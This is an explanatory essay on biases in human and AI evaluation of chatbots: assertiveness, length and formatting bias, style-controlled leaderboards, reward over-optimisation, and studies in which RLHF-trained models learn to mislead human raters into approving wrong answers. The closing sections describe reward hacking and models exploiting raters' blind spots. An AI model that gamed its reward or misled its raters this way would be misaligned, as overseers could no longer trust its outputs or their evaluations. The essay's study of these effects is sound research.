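In a second experiment, the team gave the models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language as if talking to a child, or to use long words and technical terms. Five models produced 1,500 outputs in total, including some with no style instruction. New groups of crowd workers marked the errors and rated each output's overall quality, assertiveness and complexity.

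A style instruction might also change how many errors a model makes. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo themselves carefully marked the errors in 300 of the outputs. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
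| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. In the assertive outputs, the researchers found about eleven times as many factual errors as the crowd workers reported. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers reported.

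The researchers' sample works out at about 60 outputs per style, so their figures are based on roughly 14 factual errors in the assertive outputs and six in the cautious ones. With so few errors, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. The gap between the crowd's marks and the researchers' is much too large for that explanation, at least for the assertive outputs and those with no style instruction. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing, and readers can easily recognise an assertive tone.

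Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. It is unclear how much of this is causal, since a good answer may come across as assertive because it is good. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals for reasons that have little to do with tone.

If raters do reward assertiveness, training on their preferences could make models more assertive without making them more accurate. The study's evidence for this is preliminary because it comes from one RLHF model, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which raters found more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality. But the two models have different base models, and Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores, using a different method. Blunsom and Bartolo worked at Cohere,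 which is another reason to replicate the study. Llama 2 also wasn't always assertive. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, its default response warned that doing so at home might be illegal. When told to be authoritative, it said it would guide the user through making "this exquisite liquor".

### ChatGPT and its imitators

Programmers can often test an answer by running it, which should make errors easier to catch. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each answer sentence by sentence and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information.

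Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the site, giving 56 pairs of ratings. They overlooked 39% of the incorrect answers, although every participant tried code from at least one answer. Seven said ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors, but with only twelve people they could easily have missed one.

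The programmers' preferences still followed accuracy to some extent. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. That figure alone doesn't show that they judged badly, because it depends heavily on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong.

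In 2023, several developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitation models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

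Automated tests gave very different results. The table compares the open model before and after the training. In the row on lists, the ChatGPT figure comes from asking ChatGPT the same question twice.

| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes in an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on Natural Questions, a factual test (13-billion-parameter model) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

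A model trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style almost completely, but the model's score on factual questions fell. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT did, but nearly everything in its answer was wrong.

The study didn't count the errors that crowd workers missed, so it doesn't show that they missed a large number. The 255 prompts were not the questions on the factual test, and the team had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably. The imitators had also become much better at following instructions, which deserved some credit. The study does show that a model can do nearly as well as a stronger one in people's votes while knowing far less. Using GPT-4 as the judge produced the same trends.

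*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed which properties of an answer predict people's choices in real conversations with chatbots. People were less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo. They also favoured answers that supported their own views, and clearly disliked it when a model admitted its limits. That dislike fits the low ratings for cautious answers in the Hosking study. Together with missed errors, it gives models an incentive to guess, because a confident guess will tend to be preferred to an admission of not knowing unless someone checks the guess.

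### Stronger models and expert raters

ChatGPT's 52% error rate is now out of date. But better models don't necessarily make raters' jobs easier, because the remaining errors are presumably harder to find.

Citation errors are easy to overlook because a reader has to open the source to see whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, and they added the citation counts to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. On the study's scale, one extra unit of either would give an otherwise evenly matched answer about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant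 effect. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways, but few voters seem to have opened the links.

People react more sensibly to citation problems they can see on the page. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges were less likely to choose an answer whose inline citations didn't match its reference list, a mismatch that takes a few seconds to check. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting platform for questions about scientific literature, did prefer correctly attributed citations, possibly because they knew more about the subject or cared more about the sources.

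*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators missed errors because they skimmed, filled in gaps in fluent answers themselves, and became less likely to check facts and dates once an answer seemed useful overall.

Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained, well-motivated annotators instead of an open crowd. A screening test alone probably isn't enough, since the crowd workers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had all passed one and the quality of their error marking still varied.

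*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on experts. The study used deep research reports, which AI agents write after searching and reading many sources. PhD-level specialists each proposed six research questions in areas where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. They judged whether individual claims in those reports were supported. Some claims with known answers were hidden among the others, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing these tests.

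The specialists classified only 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%) correctly, despite reporting high confidence. The researchers had created 120 of the claims by altering real sentences to introduce a mistake, such as a misattributed source or a reversed cause and effect. Someone who rejected every claim would therefore have scored 84%. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors (28% to 47%), depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they misjudged.

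Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than natural ones, so this isn't a direct estimate of how often experts miss real mistakes. The result is still worrying for overall ratings, because these experts knew the subject, had a financial reason to be careful, and were looking at specific claims. A rater who only has to say which of two reports is better would presumably catch fewer errors.

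The specialists did much better when they had evidence to judge. Huang and colleagues next showed them verdicts from AI fact-checkers, with reasons, wherever these disagreed with the current label. Accuracy rose to 80% after the first round and 90.9% after the third, when the fact-checker ran on GPT-5. In the first round, specialists switched to the correct answer in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and the AI right. They switched to a wrong answer in 4 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again, but the specialists seem to have had more trouble finding the evidence than understanding it.

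A list of error types doesn't always help raters find more errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed answers to scholarly questions, first unaided and then with such a list. All ten identified incorrect answers without the list, and they didn't recognise notably more with it. This may be because the list described the kinds of mistake to look for, but the experts still had to know or find out what was true.

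Experts can also mark down correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions. These flaws made the benchmarks substantially understate what leading models could do.

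## Length and formatting

An answer's length and formatting are visible at a glance, unlike most factual errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

The preference for longer or formatted answers is partly fair, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. It is hard to work out how much of a model's win rate comes from presentation, and then to decide whether to subtract it.

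### How far presentation moves votes

In the summarization experiment, raters' scores rose with length, and the same happens in ordinary conversations with chatbots. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, periodically shows users of its chat application two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

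A gap of 2,000 tokens is extreme. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looked at more typical differences by comparing the chosen and rejected answers in about 50,000 human votes from Arena and about 170,000 verdicts from AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

| | Arena voters: chosen | Arena voters: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
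|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative wording, such as "Sure" | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Contains a link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

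The answers people chose were 20% longer on average and somewhat more likely to contain bold text or a list. They differed very little in their use of links and emojis. The study's abstract lists links and emojis among the patterns that human evaluators and automated judges strongly favour, but according to its results section, people don't share GPT-4's preference for them.

These figures alone don't establish a bias, because the chosen and rejected answers also differed in content, and better models may use more bold text. The AlpacaEval figures for chosen answers also depend heavily on the formatting of the baseline model, which appears in every comparison and beats most of its opponents.

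During training, models may learn to exploit a preference for length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) investigates this by studying length correlations in RLHF. Zhang and colleagues cite it among the work on models that write needlessly long answers to seem more helpful.

### Pairs that differ only in formatting

To separate formatting from content, Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a given pattern, removed the pattern, and had automated judges choose between the two versions. A judge that ignored the pattern would pick each version about half the time. With 200 pairs for each pattern, a rate from about 43% to 57% could be due to chance. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and four of the other models in the study chose the version with the pattern.

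| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |

This is much better evidence of bias than the comparison of chosen and rejected answers. The 2024 preprint of *From Lists to Emojis* gives the example of a user who wanted a news headline sorted into a category. Both models answered "Arts & Culture", and the preferred answer was the one in bold, though bold can't have made three words much easier to read. Preferences for other patterns are harder to dismiss as bias. Another user wanted a Twitter bio in a casual tone, where an emoji arguably improves the answer, and removing a link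 can remove information.

Reward models differ in which formatting they prefer. FsfairX strongly favoured bold text but preferred the version without emoji 85% of the time, and its preferences mostly matched the patterns in its training data. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker, but its preference for lists is stronger, so correcting some biases can worsen one that wasn't targeted.

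Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test on people, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in human votes would remain if the content were identical.

Very little data was enough to create such a bias. The team started with 71,600 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 had labelled, and deleted every example containing the pattern they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs that differed only in that pattern, labelled the formatted version the winner, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

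| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chooses bold version | Chooses list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs, and the largest in the table was at most about 500. So few pairs are enough partly because the reward model can reduce its loss only by scoring the formatting when two answers have the same content. The team had also deleted the examples in which a formatted answer lost, so no remaining examples counted against formatting. A hundred pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, but ordinary datasets aren't neutral about formatting either. When the team left the formatted answers in and made no correction, the reward model scored the bold version higher 89% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time.

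Language models trained against biased reward models used more bold text and more lists. The effect was strongest when the reward model kept scoring the language model's new answers during training, which gave the language model more chances to find what scored highly.

Deleting formatted answers from the training data is a poor solution, because the team had to discard 57% of the comparisons to remove both patterns, and the reward model became less accurate. A reward model that produces separate scores for quality and formatting worked better. Training pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting towards zero, while the other score captures the effect of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But the team had removed the test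 pairs in which only one answer had the formatting. The result therefore shows that the correction did little damage on the remaining pairs, but not whether formatting was sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Evaluators can also correct the win rate afterwards, without changing the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this because AlpacaEval was easy to manipulate. Adding "Answer with as much detail as possible" to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

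AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with the baseline's and gives a probability that the model's is better, and the ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities. The correction starts by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$,

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

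Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects this model's results. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi$ accounts for how strongly that difficulty affects each model.

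The next step is to predict what the judge would have decided if the two answers had been equally long. The length term is then zero, and the length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains:

$$\text{LC win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$, but writes an answer one standard deviation longer. Let $\phi_m$ be 1 and ignore the difficulty term. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.4+0.76)$, or 59%. At equal length it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. If all the model's answers were like this, adjusting for length would change its result from beating the baseline to losing to it.

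Real corrections can be almost as large. In the table, a relative length of 1 means a model's answers were, on average, as long as the baseline's.

| Model | Relative length | Win rate before | Win rate after | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 0.56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 21.4% | 32.7% | Up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
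| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 1.23 | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 1.28 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |

Before the correction for length, the small Snorkel model's win rate was more than twice GPT-4's, and afterwards the two were level. Proprietary models generally rose in rank, while the biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward longer responses.

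A developer could game the correction by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving only the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and discount them. In a test with GPT-4's outputs, this trick raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small reduced the gain, but the manipulated model still scored 12.2%.

To show that the correction works, Dubois and colleagues report that it raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. The improvement isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena is also an odd standard for this purpose, because its voters favour longer answers too. A better match with Arena suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than people do, but it doesn't show that the right weight is zero.

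### Style control on Arena

Arena's own correction came in August 2024, when LMSYS, the group then running the site, added differences in style to the Bradley–Terry regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

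The $\beta$ values are the models' strengths, and each $f_k$ is the number of tokens, headers, bold elements or lists in an answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens has little effect between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but a much larger one between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

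| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation sets the standard deviation of each feature to 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation higher in lists would win just under 51% of the time. Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists by nearly three quarters, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that tend to contain them.

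These effects are small for any single vote, but an advantage that recurs in every vote can move a model several places when its competitors have similar scores. In the 2024 ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

Length had the larger coefficient, but controlling for formatting sometimes changed a model's rank more. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone raised it to 8th, so its plain formatting seems to have lowered its rank more than its brevity did.

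Scale AI found comparable shifts among newer models when it applied a similar correction in 2025. Controlling for length dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for formatting raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, from 9th to 5th, but adding controls for length and loading time returned it to 9th.

Style control appears to be the default for Arena's text leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the third-party tracking site LLM Reference, labels it the default view as of 28 October 2026. Search was an exception as of the last announced change, in August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard then switched to an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default because style affected search votes differently. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style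 control.

### What the corrections get wrong

Both methods treat the effect of length as something to remove, but length can reflect quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps could make an answer both longer and better. Refusals also link length to quality, because they tend to be short and people dislike them for good reasons. A regression with no separate term for refusals will attribute some of that dislike to length, and so give too much credit to every model that writes short answers, including those that never refuse.

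Scale AI included loading time as a style feature, and controlling for it alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th. Some users may well be impressed by a wait, but the model also uses that time for extra reasoning, and Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time could therefore remove some of the benefit of thinking.

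The length-controlled win rate still depends on how much a model writes. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it was 21.6% with a prompt for concise answers and 33.8% with a prompt for detailed ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar problem with a tuned version of Llama 3, whose score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length specified in the prompt.

It's unclear how much of this is leftover bias, because the concise answers may have been worse. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that prompting a model for one style also changes others, so asking for brevity changes more than length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* addresses length more directly by stating the required length in the instruction. Many requests don't imply a particular length, and a stated limit gives the judge something definite to check.

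The corrections also account only for features that someone thought to include. Arena's original list had no term for tone, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In May 2026, Arena found two more biases in votes from a new kind of comparison and added a term for each. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier turns of the conversation came from the same company's model. None of these terms covers the assertive tone that Hosking and colleagues associated with higher ratings, and a false claim that voters overlook will still count in a model's favour after the correction for length.

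A randomised experiment would help separate the effects of length and quality on votes. Evaluators could show voters the same content at different lengths, or with and without formatting, much as Zhang and colleagues did with automated judges. Formatting would be easier to test than length, since it is hard to double an answer's length without adding or diluting content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

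### The case for counting style

Even a perfect estimate of style's effect wouldn't settle whether to remove it. In *Beyond 'Just Style'*, an appendix to the RLHF textbook, Nathan Lambert disputes the idea that RLHF achieves little because it mostly changes how a model presents information. Lambert argues that people value style, and that a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did. On this view, style is "intertwined with what the information is", and improving it makes a model more capable and more pleasant to use.

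This is a good objection to treating every effect of presentation as an error, since numbered steps do help someone following a recipe. It is weaker for the single bold category label, or for an answer that wins because voters take its length as a sign of expertise. We can't separate these cases using votes, or using a regression that gives every list the same coefficient.

Presentation is also one of the easiest things for a user to change, as the effect of one added sentence on GPT-4 Turbo's win rate shows. People choosing a chatbot for everyday reading have reason to consult the uncorrected ranking, because they will mostly see each model's default style. A developer who plans to specify the length and format of every answer should probably give more weight to the style-controlled ranking.

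## What happens when a model is trained against raters' mistakes

Raters who miss errors or reward a confident tone will tend to overrate a model trained on their ratings, because training favours answers that raters score highly, including those they score highly by mistake.

A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose raters score an answer as

$$R = q + b\,s$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $s$ is a surface feature such as a confident tone, and $b$ is the undeserved credit that raters give for it. Suppose also that the reward model predicts $R$ perfectly, so every mistake comes from the raters. Before training, quality and tone vary independently between answers, following bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$. Training maximises the average rating minus $\beta$ times the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the exact maximum, the averages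 have shifted by

$$\Delta q = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta s = \frac{b\,\sigma_s^2}{\beta}$$

Test raters with the same bias will see a gain of $\Delta q + b\,\Delta s$, but the real gain is only $\Delta q$. To measure the real gain, evaluators need gold labels, which are the best available verdicts on correctness and come from tests, known answers or careful experts without time limits. The table uses $b = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_s = 1$.

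| Situation | Real gain in quality | Gain seen by raters who share the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Quality varies as much as tone ($\sigma_q = 1$) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Quality varies little ($\sigma_q = 0.2$) | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Quality varies little, and each unit of tone costs 0.2 units of quality | −0.02 | 0.13 |

In the first row, raters overstate the gain by a quarter, which may be tolerable. In the second, the starting model rarely produces an answer much better than its average, so training can raise ratings mainly through tone, and 86% of the apparent gain is bias. On the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would prefer the tuned model's average answer to the starting model's 57% of the time, when the difference in quality would justify 51%. In the third row, ratings rise even though the answers get worse.

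Hiring new raters for the test, as the InstructGPT team did, helps only if the new raters have a smaller $b$. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer. Mistakes that differ randomly from one rater to the next matter less because they mostly average out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every answer's score does no harm, since the ranking stays the same.

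### Over-optimisation

Real reward models are imperfect copies of the raters, which adds another source of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this error at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

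They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The gold score then follows

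$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves early on and $c$ how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2c)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/c-1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found that it still fitted.

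Larger proxies had a smaller $c$, so they tolerated more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model helped no more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result could depend heavily on their training settings.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that helps explain why quality can rise before it falls. A model writes one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious score, and the worst answer's spurious score is high enough to give it the highest reward. Average quality starts at 0.74. Mild optimisation raises it, because the better of the two common answers also has the higher reward of the two and the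 worst answer is still rare. With strong enough optimisation, the model writes the worst answer almost every time, and average quality approaches 0.4.

If the reward were quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed as is usually assumed, selecting for high reward would waste some effort on noise, but quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

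Later work has found similar curves under other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Correcting for length during training didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. Lambert describes this as a recurring pattern in RLHF training runs, in which the training reward looks healthy while other evaluations peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that under a flawed reward, quality may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

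How much optimisation is safe depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derive a limit on the achievable gain, which in simplified form is

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(K,\ \log M)}$$

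where $K$ is the KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing to gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%.

The measured peaks fitted this formula very well, but in some settings a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact form. The trend also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. This is reassuring about careless raters, but it doesn't apply to biased ones, whose errors all point the same way. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

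Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the tuned model's own answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into $k$ such rounds adds $c\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation, with smaller benefits each round. If the raters share a bias, the fresh comparisons will contain it too.

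*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case in a model trained for legal reasoning. During training, its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by 86 words on average. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, as the proxy reward rose. The study calls the failure strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that avoid reaching a verdict.

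Human evaluation should catch the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Their gold model stood in for human raters, so a falling gold score means that people would like the answers less. The gold model was trained on human rankings, and their set-up can't detect its biases because the gold score would count them as quality. They name this as their main limitation, and mention raters who pick an answer that only appears to do what the raters want. Studying that problem requires real raters and an independent way of knowing which answers are right.

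### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran such a study in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They distinguished three rewards and measured them on two tasks, QuALITY (questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens) and APPS (hard programming problems).

| Reward | QuALITY | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| True: is the output correct? | Matches the answer chosen by three to five people without time limits | Passes all the dataset's tests, 34 per problem on average |
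| Human: do raters think it is correct? | Three minutes per answer | Ten minutes per program |
| Proxy: what does training maximise? | The score from a reward model | Passing the two easiest tests |

For QuALITY, the researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. They trained one version against a reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and another against a general reward model trained on about 39,000 Arena votes. Both versions started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already had some training on human-written arguments.

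Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they watched how their raters checked code. In a pilot, the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A proxy that gave a program credit for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

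The raters were better qualified and better motivated than ordinary crowdworkers. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after dropping ten who did badly in training. They paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For APPS, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python and could run the programs on their own test cases. Raters judged 250 questions per dataset without knowing which model had produced an output.

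Correctness barely changed after training, but approval went up in all three settings. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
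| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On QuALITY with the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random, though they had not been doing well to begin with. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people check long material in a hurry, which is common in practice, and not what careful readers would conclude.

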